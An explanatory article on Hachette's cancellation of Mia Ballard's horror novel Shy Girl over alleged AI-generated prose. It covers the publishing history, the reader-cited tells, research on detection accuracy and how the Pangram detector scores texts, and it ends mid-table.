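# The withdrawal of Mia Ballard's novel Shy Girl over alleged AI authorship

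## Shy Girl and how a self-published novel reaches a major publisher

The American writer Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette, one of the largest trade publishers in the United States, then bought it, released it in Britain that November and scheduled an American edition for April 2026. On 19 March 2026, a day after The New York Times approached the company with evidence that the prose was AI-generated, Hachette cancelled the American edition and said it would discontinue the British one. Ballard denies using AI. She says an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version used AI without her knowledge, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* repeated The New York Times's judgement that apparently no major publisher had pulled a commercial novel over alleged AI use before.

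The AI in question is a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, which can write sentences, scenes or whole chapters on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. AI-generated text here means prose whose sentences a language model produced, even if a person later edited them. AI-assisted text is prose that a person wrote while using a language model for part of the work, such as editing, outlining or research. An author who asks a chatbot to list the loose ends in her plot, and then resolves them herself, has written AI-assisted text. If she pastes in a chapter and keeps the chatbot's rewritten version, the chapter is AI-generated even though she invented its events. Ballard has not said how much of her manuscript the editor changed, or how; she told the Times that she could not discuss it because she planned legal action.

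### The novel and its author

Gia, the narrator, is thirty and broke. She has lost her accounting job, has obsessive-compulsive disorder, no longer speaks to her alcoholic father and has one real friend. Facing eviction, she joins a sugar-dating site to find a wealthier partner who will support her. There she meets Nathan, who offers to clear her debts if she will be his pet. According to the publisher's sales page, Hachette Book Group's *Shy Girl*, she would wear a collar, drink from a bowl and sleep in a cage for eight hours a day, then go home. Instead, Nathan keeps her captive for seven years, and she gradually turns into an animal in body and mind. The opening scene, reprinted in the publishing newsletter SHuSH's *Shy Girl is a window to the future*, comes from late in her captivity and has Gia in a pink dress that scratches against her fur. At the end, Nathan decides to release her,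 and she kills him and runs off into the wild.

Hachette Book Group's *Acquisition Announcement* called the book "fem-gore", a label for graphic horror about women's anger, and recommended it to fans of *Nightbitch*, Rachel Yoder's novel about a mother who believes she is becoming a dog. Ballard said in the announcement that she had written about "the quiet girls, the good girls, the obedient ones" who turn monstrous when pushed too far.

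Little else about her is public. Her standard biography describes her as a poet and fiction writer who lives in Northern California with her partner and dog. In a 2025 interview that The Independent quoted, she named the films *Carrie* and *Possession* as influences and said she has OCD herself. Her first novel, *Sugar*, also self-published, came out in late 2024. It gathered more than 3,000 ratings on the reader-review site Goodreads and a cult following, according to *A Major Book Release Was Scrapped Due to AI Accusations* in the book newsletter litlaughluv.

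A self-publishing author can upload finished files to a retailer such as Amazon, set a price, and have the book on sale within days, without a publisher's approval. She does the editing, cover and page layout herself or pays someone else to do them. Ballard's paperback ran to 237 pages and cost $15. Press reports put its release in February 2025, while NetGalley, a site that gives reviewers free digital copies before publication, lists the date as 1 March. On NetGalley, 404 members rated this edition, some in January, before the book was on sale and months before any publisher announced a deal.

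By litlaughluv's account, *Shy Girl* soon overtook *Sugar* and filled readers' social media feeds, then vanished from Amazon at the height of its popularity. Second-hand copies began to sell at inflated prices. Readers at first attributed the disappearance to the Hachette deal, but there was also a dispute about the cover. It showed a dog from a painting by Whyn Lewis, which Ballard had reportedly found on Pinterest and used without permission, and Lewis asked her to take the book down. A Goodreads reviewer who had complained about this in September 2025 added a note in January 2026 saying that Ballard had addressed the matter openly and that the infringement was unintentional. Hachette's editions carried new artwork.

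### The usual route to print

A novel by an unknown writer normally takes far longer to reach a company of Hachette's size. The writer finishes a manuscript and sends literary agents a one-page pitch called a query letter, often with the opening chapters. Agents live on commission from what they sell, so they turn down nearly everything. An agent who accepts the book may ask for revisions before submitting it to editors at several imprints, the named publishing lines within larger companies. An editor who wants the book still has to persuade colleagues in sales and marketing that it will make money, and if more than one house makes an offer, the agent can hold an auction. Wildfire, the Hachette UK imprint that later bought *Shy Girl*, acquired two books by M. L. Rio in a four-way auction, according to The Bookseller, with a London agent selling on behalf of the author's American agent.

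The contract that follows sets the advance and royalties, and usually includes a warranty, a binding promise by the author that the work is original and her own. Editors work first on plot and character, then on the sentences. A copy-editor then checks grammar, consistency and facts. In Pipeline Artists' *Publishing Part 3*, a novelist who had moved from self-publishing described going from controlling everything to working with an editorial team through months of successive rounds of edits. Advance copies go to reviewers, booksellers and other novelists, whose praise ends up on the cover. Publication commonly comes a year or more after the contract is signed.

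Most of this is slow because several people, each with a reason to say no, have to read the manuscript closely. A publisher can skip much of that when a book is already on sale. Instead of waiting for a query letter and a round of submissions, an editor can buy a copy, check its sales rank and read hundreds of customer reviews. Because the text is already finished, the publisher only has to agree terms, tidy the prose, add something new for people who own the first edition, and print.

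### How Hachette bought the book

The publishing consultant Thad McIlroy pieced together much of what is known about the sale in *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year* (2026). No agent represented the novel, and Hachette UK contracted with Ballard directly through Areen Ali, a commissioning editor at Wildfire. Ali told The Bookseller in June 2025 that it had been "such a pleasure to work with Mia on refining her brilliant novel".

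According to several news reports, Orbit, an imprint of the American company Hachette Book Group, bought the book from its author. But according to Orbit's announcement, which McIlroy dates to 30 July, its editor Angelica Chong acquired the North American rights from Rebecca Folland at Wildfire. The British imprint therefore already held those rights and passed them to a sister company. So two editors chose *Shy Girl*, but the second acquired a novel that colleagues in London had already bought.

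Wildfire published the novel on 6 November 2025, about five months after Ali's remark and nine months after Ballard first put the book on sale. Orbit planned to publish a $19.99 paperback on 7 April 2026 under Run For It, its horror list.

Ballard says AI was used in the self-published version, so it matters how heavily Hachette edited the text. The full extent of the editing is not public. McIlroy borrowed a copy of the self-published version through the San Francisco Public Library and compared it with the Wildfire edition. He found copy-edits throughout, a new section called "Before: Beverly's Story" and, after the end of the novel, a short story called "Harold". He mentions no restructuring or rewritten chapters. Page counts don't show how much the text changed, because Hachette's sales page lists the American edition at 352 pages and the trade magazine Publishers Weekly lists it at 256,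 a gap too wide to reflect anything but layout or early estimates.

Ali's word "refining" could cover almost any amount of work, but general practice suggests a light edit. Emily Hughes, a writer and editor who had read *Shy Girl* in 2025 without suspecting AI, said that the editing a self-published book receives on its way to a traditional publisher is "almost always minimal" (quoted in *A nightmare story for our time*, an issue of the Book Riot newsletter by Schinsky, Jensen, Williams and colleagues, 2026). McIlroy argues that even a copy-edit means somebody at Hachette read the manuscript line by line and still noticed nothing wrong. McIlroy has a point, but a copy-editor reads for errors, and this text had many. Buyers of the first edition complained of typos, pages that stopped halfway down and paragraphs that broke off mid-sentence.

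### Why publishers buy books that are already on sale

McIlroy says publishers acquire self-published books mainly because of the online chatter and the sales that come with it. A publisher that takes on a new novel is guessing what people will want, and most such guesses lose money. A self-published novel has already been tested on readers at the author's expense.

By 2025, it was well established for publishers to take on successful self-published books. Melissa Blair had self-published her fantasy novel *A Broken Blade* as a hobby, expecting a small readership on BookTok, TikTok's book community. It became a sensation there, and Union Square & Co. took it on, Publishers Weekly reported. Keila Shaheen had sold more than a million copies of *The Shadow Work Journal* by the time she began working with Simon and Schuster, according to Friedman's *Self-published author of Shadow Work Journal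 moves to Simon & Schuster*. Mira, a Harlequin imprint, paid seven figures for six books by the romance writer Sadie Kincaid, four of which she had already self-published. In Publishers Weekly's report of that deal, Mira's editorial director spoke of a "loyal and growing fan base".

SHuSH, a newsletter from the Canadian publisher Sutherland House, argues that the big houses increasingly search Amazon for anything with sales momentum, and so let rankings and viral videos replace their own judgement. It borrows the telecoms insult "dumb pipes" for companies that carry material without adding anything to it. The newsletter concedes that most publishing still works as it always did. A publisher can also buy a self-published book without cutting out the people who would normally read it first. Kincaid had an agent, who negotiated her sale, but *Shy Girl* had none and reached British bookshops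 less than six months after it was announced.

The novel's online following did not lead to large sales for Wildfire, at least in print. The British edition had sold about 1,800 copies by March 2026, when the novel had nearly 4,900 ratings on Goodreads. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because many of the raters were Americans, owned the first edition or had read a free advance copy.

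### Early reception

Those ratings were good for most of the book's life. In mid-January 2026 Goodreads' *Shy Girl* showed 4,120 of them, which work out at an average of 3.77 out of five:

| Stars | Ratings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,083 |
| 4 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 835 |
| 2 | 318 |
| 1 | 184 |

Admirers said that they could not stop reading and that the book made them feel physically sick, and they often praised the style. One said she could tell that Ballard was a poet, and others copied out many of their favourite sentences. Several singled out the treatment of Gia's OCD. Critics found the middle of the book a long stretch of torture with little point, and the revenge too brief and too late to justify the wait. They also called the writing repetitive, and by September 2025 at least one reviewer on the site wondered whether AI had written it.

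Endorsements from the book trade were warmer. Hachette's sales page carries ten, most of them from novelists. Hannah Whitten, a bestselling fantasy writer, praised it as the most disturbing book she had read in years, and Hailey Piper, who has won the Bram Stoker Award for horror, called it "a perfect nightmare". Another endorsement came from Brandon Baker, whose name is also on an enthusiastic Goodreads review from March 2025, when the book was still self-published.

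The professional review in Publishers Weekly, *Shy Girl* (2026), dated 27 January, was less favorable. The reviewer called the novel a "lackluster sophomore outing" without much new to say and a simplified blend of *Nightbitch* and Emma Donoghue's *Room*, but found the violence vivid and hard to look away from. The review does not mention AI.

By the cancellation in March, the Goodreads average had dropped to 3.52, on roughly 4,900 ratings. If nobody changed an earlier rating, the roughly 780 added in those two months averaged about 2.2 stars.

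## The signs in the prose that readers took as evidence of AI

### From poor reviews to a public accusation

Readers called *Shy Girl* careless before anyone mentioned AI. In May 2025 a Goodreads reviewer objected to its bizarre formatting, typos and repeated phrases, and in July another thought at first that the book was a draft. On 24 July a third wrote, "really bad. pretty sure this was AI generated or smth". The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use* later quoted this one-star review to show that the speculation had started with readers. Another reviewer who came to suspect AI had first thought the broken pages were meant to show the narrator losing her mind.

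By 10 January 2026, suspicion of AI use was familiar enough for one reader to address it in a five-star review of an advance copy. The reader denied that the novel was repetitive or felt AI-generated, and credited "a fearlessly creative mind".

The accusation reached a larger audience that month through Reddit. A user called herendethelesson posted a long description of habits they had learned to recognize in chatbot prose, including lists, scents and em-dashes, and said *Shy Girl* had them all. The Daily Dot's *The book is dead* treats this post as the origin of the allegations, although the July review is half a year older. *Writer denies it, but publisher pulls horror novel*, from the news digest Briefly, quotes the thread as calling Ballard's writing "truly indistinguishable from an LLM" (a large language model) and adding that if she had not used AI, she was a terrible writer. *Tried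 by Algorithm*, an essay by whitneyafoster arguing that the process was unfair whatever Ballard had done, reports that the thread drew more than 300 comments, including one from a user who claimed to be a book editor.

Another self-described editor reviewed the book on Goodreads on 22 January and was "quite certain" that ChatGPT had written it. Within about a week, the YouTube channel frankie's shelf released a video two hours and forty minutes long called "I'm pretty sure this book is AI slop". It had passed 1.2 million views by the March news coverage and 1.5 million by April, according to *'Shy Girl' controversy indicative of the future of AI in publishing* (2026) in The Post, a student newspaper in Ohio. The AI detector Pangram also flagged 78% of the text.

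Ballard replied in the comments under the video that she had not used AI. She wrote that a member of her writing group had edited and formatted the book, changed much of the wording, urged her to be more poetic, and may have put parts of it through an AI tool. By early February she was receiving racial slurs, according to a Goodreads reviewer who had given the novel one star and wanted the bullying to stop.

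Brandon Baker, whose endorsement was on the cover, updated his review on 29 January. He said he remembered typos and strange phrasings but had never suspected AI because he had never used it or knowingly read anything it produced. Other readers lowered their scores, including one who had enjoyed the book but now gave it one star because of the AI allegation and the cover art. Goodreads eventually showed 474 one-star ratings, but some were reactions to the accusation, so the total isn't evidence that hundreds of readers independently noticed the same thing.

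### The tells and their possible causes

The critics and later The New York Times, as quoted by The Week, named much the same signs. Language models first learn to predict the next word, and companies then tune them on people's judgments of which answers are better. Both steps could encourage these writing habits. Researchers have measured several of the habits, but explanations of their causes are mostly plausible inference.

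Strained metaphors drew the most scorn. The editor on Goodreads picked out "His amusement curled like smoke" and said the same phrase had appeared in other ChatGPT books. Lips curl in amusement and smoke curls in the air, so each word plausibly follows the last, but the sentence gives a reader nothing to picture. In *granta, ketchup randomness, and the problem with AI metaphors*, a post about a different accused story, the blogger aionwikipedia compared such metaphors to a condiment poured over the prose and said they make no sense once a reader considers the whole image. But people also build similes from ones they half remember, and readers disagree about which ones fail. In February 2025, for example, an enthusiastic Goodreads reviewer quoted Ballard's phrase "a calm so thin it feels like the edge of a blade".

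The best-known count is of the word "sharp", which a Reddit user reported appears 186 times in the novel. *A Light at the End of the Slop Tunnel, Part I* (2026), in the student newspaper The Carolinian, gives 159 times in 237 pages, or about once every page and a half. A language model predicts each word from the text before it, so a word it has used often becomes more likely to appear again. If someone generates chapters in separate sessions, the model has no record of the earlier ones and can produce the same stock phrases each time. Human novelists also overuse favorite words, though copy-editors usually cut most of them. Ballard said she could not afford a professional editor for the first edition. Without counts from other self-published horror novels, it is unclear how unusual either figure is.

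The prose was also repetitive on a larger scale. In *Dog Eat Dog*, the novelist chandlerks discussed the scene where Gia first sees the dog cage and asks Nathan whether he has a dog, and found that the passage between her question and his answer adds nothing. Chandlerks thought this "compressibility" might be the real sign of AI. A model can easily produce plausible paragraphs that a scene doesn't need, but so can a writer trying to stretch a short manuscript.

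The rule of three is the habit of listing things in threes. According to the YouTube video, even a description of where a latch sits on a door follows it. Ballard's author's note has three triads in four sentences: "caretakers, peacekeepers, and forgivers", "to endure, to adapt, to rise above", and "feral and bloody and unapologetic". Triads are common in speeches, advertising and polished essays, which are plentiful in training data, and people judging a model's answers probably find them satisfyingly complete. Teachers of rhetoric have recommended them since antiquity for the same reason. Ballard's note, which is about women's anger, is close to a speech, and at least two early reviewers quoted it with approval.

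Readers complained about melodramatic adjectives and about modifiers in general. The Goodreads editor wrote that every noun had a "flaccid adjective" in front of it. At one point Gia, who is turning into a dog, thinks, "I can't help but laugh, quietly, bitterly, at the absurdity of it". Chandlerks objected that no dog would think this. Models may produce so much heightened language because people rating their output often see only short samples, in which it can pass for good writing. Ballard writes horror and poetry, and writers of both also use a lot of heightened language.

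The gaps in logic are easier to check because they concern events. Gia tells her friend that she has "made a list of potential risks and how to mitigate them", then disappears without giving anyone the address. Her obsessive-compulsive disorder is prominent at first but plays almost no part once Nathan has locked her up. She grows fur and claws, yet later stands upright, speaks and drives a car. The heading "Year One" comes about ten pages before she learns that she isn't going home. Models produce inconsistencies like these in long texts, particularly when someone generates the text in pieces. A human author can do the same by revising one chapter and forgetting another. chandlerks also excused some of Gia's recklessness because horror characters have to walk into the trap.

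Odd formatting is the weakest of these signs. A language model outputs text without pages, so it cannot end a page halfway down. Pasting from a chat window may add stray line breaks, but so can moving a manuscript between word processors. Ballard said that she was working on a broken laptop, that someone else did the formatting, and that Hachette's edition did not have these faults. Typos are, if anything, a sign of human work, since current models rarely misspell words.

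### How well readers recognize AI prose

How far these signs can be trusted depends on how often people who rely on them are right. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) tested this on fiction in *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*. They cut twelve detective novels, six by Agatha Christie and six by Dorothy L. Sayers, into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then rewrote each excerpt, keeping the key details but changing the structure. The researchers showed 119 people five pairs of original and rewritten excerpts each, and gave them 90 seconds per pair to identify the AI version. Of 595 answers, 297 (49.9%) were correct, about what random guessing would give.

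Simple computer programs did far better on the same kind of excerpt. Five standard classifiers that looked only at which words an excerpt contained were right between 93% and 98% of the time. The researchers could inspect how the most accurate one worked, and found that GPT-4.1 had used a wider range of synonyms, replacing "said" with "remarked" or "responded", "cried" with "exclaimed", and "beautiful" with "exquisite". They calculated that word choice varied about 22% more in the rewritten excerpts than in the originals. A program can add up thousands of small differences in word frequency that a reader would not notice individually.

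Some of those differences came from the choice of books. GPT-4.1 replaced British usage of the 1920s and 1930s with modern, often American, English. The word "exited" never appears in the human excerpts used for training but appears 61 times in the rewritten ones. A program trained to distinguish Christie and Sayers from one model's paraphrases might do much worse on a new American horror novel. The human result is also narrow despite its 595 answers, because everyone saw the same five pairs and few participants were native English speakers.

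Even so, the experiment is closer than most to Ballard's account of her manuscript, because a person supplied the plot, names and dialogue and a machine supplied only the sentences. The model also varied its vocabulary more than the human authors did when told to rewrite, which complicates the complaint about "sharp". A model can overuse a few words and still vary common ones such as "said", so a repeated word is evidence of AI only if models are known to overuse that word.

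*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of AI authorship, cites several other experiments in which untrained readers also scored close to chance. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people judging short self-descriptions were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers judging poems were right 46.6% of the time, and they rated the AI's poems above the human poets' for rhythm and beauty.

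Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, got a very different result. They hired freelancers to judge 300 nonfiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by language models given the same headlines. Four people who never used such models, or never for writing, caught 56.7% of the AI articles in the first batch but also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five people who regularly used models for writing or editing caught 92.7% and flagged about 4% of the human articles. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, an AI article that it classified as human.

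The two studies differ in almost everything that could matter:

| | Suvanto and colleagues | Russell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 119 people, not selected for experience with AI | Five frequent users who had passed a test |
| Text | Four to seven lines of detective fiction | Whole nonfiction articles of several hundred words |
| Time | 90 seconds per pair | No fixed limit per article; about 8 to 12 an hour |
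| AI version | Paraphrase of the human passage | New article written from the headline |
| Judgment counted | Each person's answer | Majority of five |

Longer texts give a habit more chances to appear, and a model writing from a headline has to supply the structure, examples and ending as well as the words. Those five readers were also unusual. After one person did very well in a pilot, Russell and colleagues tried ten more experienced users with similar backgrounds and kept only the four who passed two rounds of testing. So using ChatGPT every day does not by itself make someone a good judge of whether AI wrote a text.

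The five chosen readers were also not reliable individually. One flagged 30% of the human articles as AI in a batch where Anthropic's Claude had written the rest, and another missed every AI article that the researchers had instructed a model to disguise. They did well as a group because they looked for different things, such as overused words, groups of three, unnatural quotations or a lack of surprise.

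The people who accused *Shy Girl* had a whole novel to read, which puts them closer to Russell's experts than to readers of a few lines by Christie. The editor on Goodreads claimed relevant experience, having read other books by ChatGPT, while Baker said he had none. But nobody had tested either of them. Once the Reddit thread and the video were public, later readers knew what they were supposed to find, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who judged separately.

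AI writing may also be harder to recognize in fiction. In a small pilot with stories from a Reddit writing forum, four of the inexperienced readers caught 62.5% of the AI stories, mostly through superficial clues such as the slang and capital letters in the human ones. Training in literature seems to affect how much people like AI prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that, when the model had received only instructions and examples, readers with graduate training in creative writing liked a passage less the more strongly a detector identified it as AI. This link was much weaker among college-educated general readers. That is consistent with thousands of people rating *Shy Girl* highly while a few found it unbearable, though an overwritten novel by a human could divide readers the same way.

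### Judging the story instead of the sentences

Because anyone can edit a sentence, some researchers look for signs in what happens in a story and how the author tells it. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 published short stories by human authors and had a language model work out a writing prompt for each. Five other models then wrote stories from the same prompts, bringing the total to 61,608 stories, with an average length of about 4,750 words.

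Next, they compared a sample of stories to find how the human and AI versions differed, and turned the differences into 304 questions with fixed answers, such as how often the story jumps in time or whether the narrator states the theme. A language model answered the questions for every story. To exclude style, the researchers dropped 47 questions about features such as sentence rhythm and figurative language, and trained a classifier on the remaining 257.

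It reached a macro-F1 of 93.2% on stories it had not seen. F1 combines the share of stories labeled as AI that really are AI with the share of all AI stories that the program finds. Macro-F1 averages the separate scores for AI and human stories. Five-sixths of the stories were AI-generated, so a program could otherwise do well by labeling every story as AI. With the style questions restored, the score rose to 96.0%, and ordinary classifiers trained on the raw text scored over 99%. The wording was therefore stronger evidence than the plots, but the plots alone were enough to separate most of the AI stories from the human ones.

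Some of the largest differences were these:

| Feature of the story | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Conveys emotion through bodily sensation | 81% | 38% |
| Uses imagery of smell | 82% | 57% |
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Has no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| Refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

The figure for smell supports the Reddit poster, who had listed scents among the warning signs. The gaps in logic fit the pattern of AI writing less well, because the AI stories had tighter chains of cause and effect and fewer loose ends than the human ones. The heroine's illness, father and best friend all drop out of the novel, and StoryScope associates loose ends like these more with human writers.

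To see whether light editing would hide an AI story, researchers had a model rewrite clichés, purple prose and other weak passages in 278 stories by Google's Gemini. The macro-F1 score for detection fell from 95.5% to 93.9%. *SlopShape* (2026) used the same approach on commercial web posts and got a similar result. Its structural classifier scored 97.0% on the original posts and 96.1% after rewording. Of 1,450 AI posts, it misclassified 9 as human before rewording and 18 after.

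Ballard says the story of *Shy Girl* was hers and that someone else may have put parts of the text through AI. Chandlerks suspects that she devised the plot and characters and that a language model wrote most of the prose. On either account, a detection method that ignores sentences could judge the novel human and be right about the plot, but miss any AI-generated text. Such a method might help test a claim that a machine had invented the whole book, but the online critics were mainly talking about the prose.

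### How the tells change

The date of a text also matters, because each generation of models writes a little differently. In Russell and colleagues' 2025 study of nonfiction, experts associated avoiding dashes with AI and varied punctuation with human writers. A year later, the Reddit poster cited em-dashes as evidence of AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has since cut back on them, according to *StoryScope*. One expert in the 2025 study had learned to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, then failed to identify 25 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, which used both.

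People can also remove tells on purpose. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned models by training them further on the works of particular authors. Before fine-tuning, clichés and related features of style explained about 16% of the link between how detectable a passage was as AI and how much the trained writers disliked it, but afterwards they explained almost none.

*Shy Girl* went on sale in February 2025, so any AI model used to write the self-published text must have been available by then. The text should be compared with the output of models such as GPT-4o, one of those Russell and colleagues tested, rather than the models in *StoryScope*, which are all newer. Readers who learned the signs of AI writing from a chatbot in 2026 could look for the wrong patterns in a book from a year earlier.

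### What a list of tells can establish about one book

A tell is useful only to the extent that it is more common in AI-generated text than in human text. *StoryScope* found smell imagery in 82% of its AI stories and 57% of its human ones, so finding it multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 82/57, or about 1.4. Emotion conveyed through the body multiplies them by about 2.1. If the two tells were independent, finding both in a story that had even odds of being AI-generated would raise the odds to about three to one, or a 75% chance. They probably aren't independent, because a writer who likes sensory prose will do both, so the second tell adds less evidence than this calculation assumes.

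A long list of signs can look like stronger evidence than it is, because repeated adjectives, strained similes and padded scenes may all follow from one cause, such as a model or an inexperienced novelist trying hard to sound poetic. On the writers' forum Litopia, Pamela Jo, in *Editor weighs in on ShyGirl*, said that many of the samples offered as proof "looked like just really bad writing". Someone in the Reddit thread had also said that Ballard was a terrible writer if she had not used AI. To rule out bad writing as the explanation, a critic would have to show that *Shy Girl* has more of these faults than bad novels from before ChatGPT, not just count them in *Shy Girl*. The same applies to a report that listed 46 em-dashes and 18 "not X, but Y" constructions in Jerry Falade's crime novel, according to SmarterArticles (2026), in *Guilty Until Proven Human*. Falade denies writing the novel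 with AI.

The signs still have some value as evidence despite this objection. Specific phrases that recur in known ChatGPT books are better evidence than clumsiness, and experienced readers can be right about a text before they can explain why. Chandlerks bought both editions and concluded that a language model had written most of the prose, but admitted having no proof. Chandlerks had hardly noticed the patterns in the video while reading, and would not have reached that conclusion with any confidence without the controversy.

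*Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, separates three tasks that the online argument conflated: judging whether a text resembles machine writing, working out what process produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it. Signs in the prose mainly help with the first. With enough of them, and good comparison figures, they might make AI generation the most likely explanation for a passage. But a sentence that Ballard generated with AI herself would look the same as one that her editor generated without telling her.

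## The 78 per cent score and how AI detectors work

The 78% score came from Pangram, an AI detection company that Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded in 2023. Spero, its chief executive, calls himself "the internet's slop janitor", according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). He heard about the accusations while readers were arguing over the prose of *Shy Girl*, ran the full text through Pangram and posted the result, 78% AI-generated, on X on 22 January 2026. He told The New York Times (2026) he was very confident that the book was "largely A.I. generated, or very heavily A.I. assisted".

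Spero's 78% figure is the share of the novel's text that Pangram classified as AI-written, with the rest classified as human-written. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, complained that many people mistake such a figure for the probability that AI wrote the whole text. Pangram reports its confidence separately, as high, medium or low.

### Which text Spero tested

The Drey Dossier's *91 Percent Human* reports that the address of OceanofPDF, a site that distributes pirated books, appears repeatedly in the flagged passages of the Pangram report Spero linked to. It infers that Spero tested a pirated PDF, which seems likely, and argues that scanning or file conversion could have altered the words before Pangram processed them. The file was called "Shy_Girl_-_Mia_Ballard.pdf", which doesn't show whether the copy came from the self-published edition or Wildfire's.

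Pangram's own documentation gives this worry some support. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) recommends plain text or Word files over PDFs, because extracting text from a PDF can introduce mistakes, and advises users to remove headers and footers first. Pangram released version 3.1 six days before Spero's post, so he probably used that version. Even so, a stray web address on each page is unlikely to explain most of a 78% result. The software ignores spacing and capital letters, and it bases each judgment on about 75 words or more, only one of which would be the address.

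### Detectors that measure predictability

Early AI detectors relied on perplexity, which Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* defines as how unexpected each word in a text is. A language model goes through the text from the beginning and assigns a probability to each word based on the words before it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. Suppose the words in a four-word phrase get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the geometric mean is the fourth root of that, about 1/2.8, so the perplexity is about 2.8. This means that the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among slightly fewer than three equally likely words.

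Language models tend to pick likely words, so their output usually has low perplexity. These detectors also measure burstiness, or how much perplexity varies across the text. People often follow a run of ordinary sentences with an odd one, while a model's prose tends to be more even. The detectors flag text that is both predictable and even.

Detectors can mislabel human writing because people write predictable text too. Andrew Wheeler's *Pangram is good* (2026) gives the example of GPTZero, a competing detector, labeling the US Constitution as AI-generated. Famous documents appear so often in a model's training data that it can predict them almost word for word. Detectors may also mislabel the work of people writing in a second language, who use a smaller vocabulary, and of genre novelists who like stock phrases.

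### How Pangram learns to tell AI prose from human prose

Pangram is a classifier, a program trained on examples with known answers. Spero explained its training to the podcast host Patrick McKenzie in *How AI detection actually works, with Pangram's Max Spero*. The company starts with human texts, such as a restaurant review or a 500-word school essay on *Moby-Dick*, and asks a language model to write a counterpart to each one, of the same kind and on the same subject. Without this pairing, the human examples might be mostly novels and the AI examples mostly essays, and the classifier could score well just by telling novels from essays.

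The classifier is built like a language model, except that its last layer outputs a category instead of the next word. During training, it predicts which texts in the collection are AI-generated, and a program adjusts its internal settings after each batch to make the same mistakes less likely. The developers then run the trained classifier on more human text, add the texts it wrongly flags to the training data along with new AI counterparts, and train it again. The research group Epoch AI, which tested Pangram in 2026, calls this "hard-negative mining" and says the company reports that repeated rounds push the false positive rate toward zero.

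Pangram also trains the classifier on human texts that AI models have edited to different degrees, according to Pangram's *Introducing AI Assistance Detection*. This training gave it labels between "human" and "AI". Emi and colleagues explain that the developers weight the training to make false positives five times less likely than false negatives. They accept more missed AI text in return for fewer human texts wrongly flagged as AI.

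A classifier trained like this gives a score without reasons, so nobody can dispute the 78% passage by passage, the way people disputed the list of tells. Readers who cite smoke metaphors or the word "sharp" can be wrong, but anyone can check their claims against the book. Spero told McKenzie that he often cannot tell whether a formulaic letter is AI-generated even when Pangram can, and that the software must be detecting something deeper than "delve" and em-dashes.

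Version 3.1 can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words, and 1,024 of them come to roughly 750 words of English. For anything longer, the software cuts the text into overlapping windows and gives each a score between 0 and 1. It goes back with smaller windows to places where the score is uncertain or where neighboring windows disagree, then merges neighbors with similar scores and removes outliers. The score for each window determines its label. Pangram's *Model card* for version 3.3, a later release, gives these cut-offs, and the descriptions come from the documentation for 3.1:

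| Window score | Label | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | Human | A person wrote it, perhaps with trivial AI help |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Lightly AI-assisted | AI fixed grammar, updated phrasing or translated |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Moderately AI-assisted | AI rewrote large portions, added detail or changed the tone |
| 0.75 or more | AI-generated | Straight from a chatbot, or a human text that AI rewrote so heavily that it became the main author |

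### From windows to a score for a whole book

A book's score depends on which labels count. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, who used Pangram to classify thousands of ebooks sold on Amazon, counted every window with any label other than human:

score = 100 × (windows not labeled human ÷ all windows)

Suppose Pangram divides a novel into 200 windows and labels 120 as AI-generated, 20 as moderately assisted, 16 as lightly assisted and 44 as human. The first three labels cover 156 windows, so the score is 156/200, or 78%. A second novel with 156 lightly assisted windows and 44 human ones also scores 78%, though its author may only have accepted a grammar tool's suggestions. If only the AI-generated windows count, the first novel scores 60% and the second scores zero. Windows also differ in length, so the percentage of windows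 isn't exactly the percentage of words.

News reports described Spero's 78% as the share of the novel that was AI-generated, which suggests he used the stricter count, but they didn't break it down by label. By August 2026, Pangram's software labeled a whole text "AI" only if it found more than 80% of it to be AI-generated, according to a Semafor report excerpted in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). Under that later threshold, a book at 78% would be classed as mixed.

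### Independent tests on fiction

Two groups outside the company have tested Pangram on fiction. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages written by people before 2020. Of these, 1,000 were excerpts, averaging 967 words, from novels on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Four language models then reworded each passage, keeping its substance and structure. The two economists, both at the University of Chicago, declared no financial conflict of interest.

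Epoch AI published its test in August 2026. A coding agent collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, all from before 2022, and a third of them were fiction. Three leading 2026 models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then wrote two sets of passages. For the first, Epoch AI showed the model five real passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. For the second, it gave only a basic request on the same topic, such as a short story about a lost dog.

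These are the results for fiction:

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas: human excerpts flagged as AI | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
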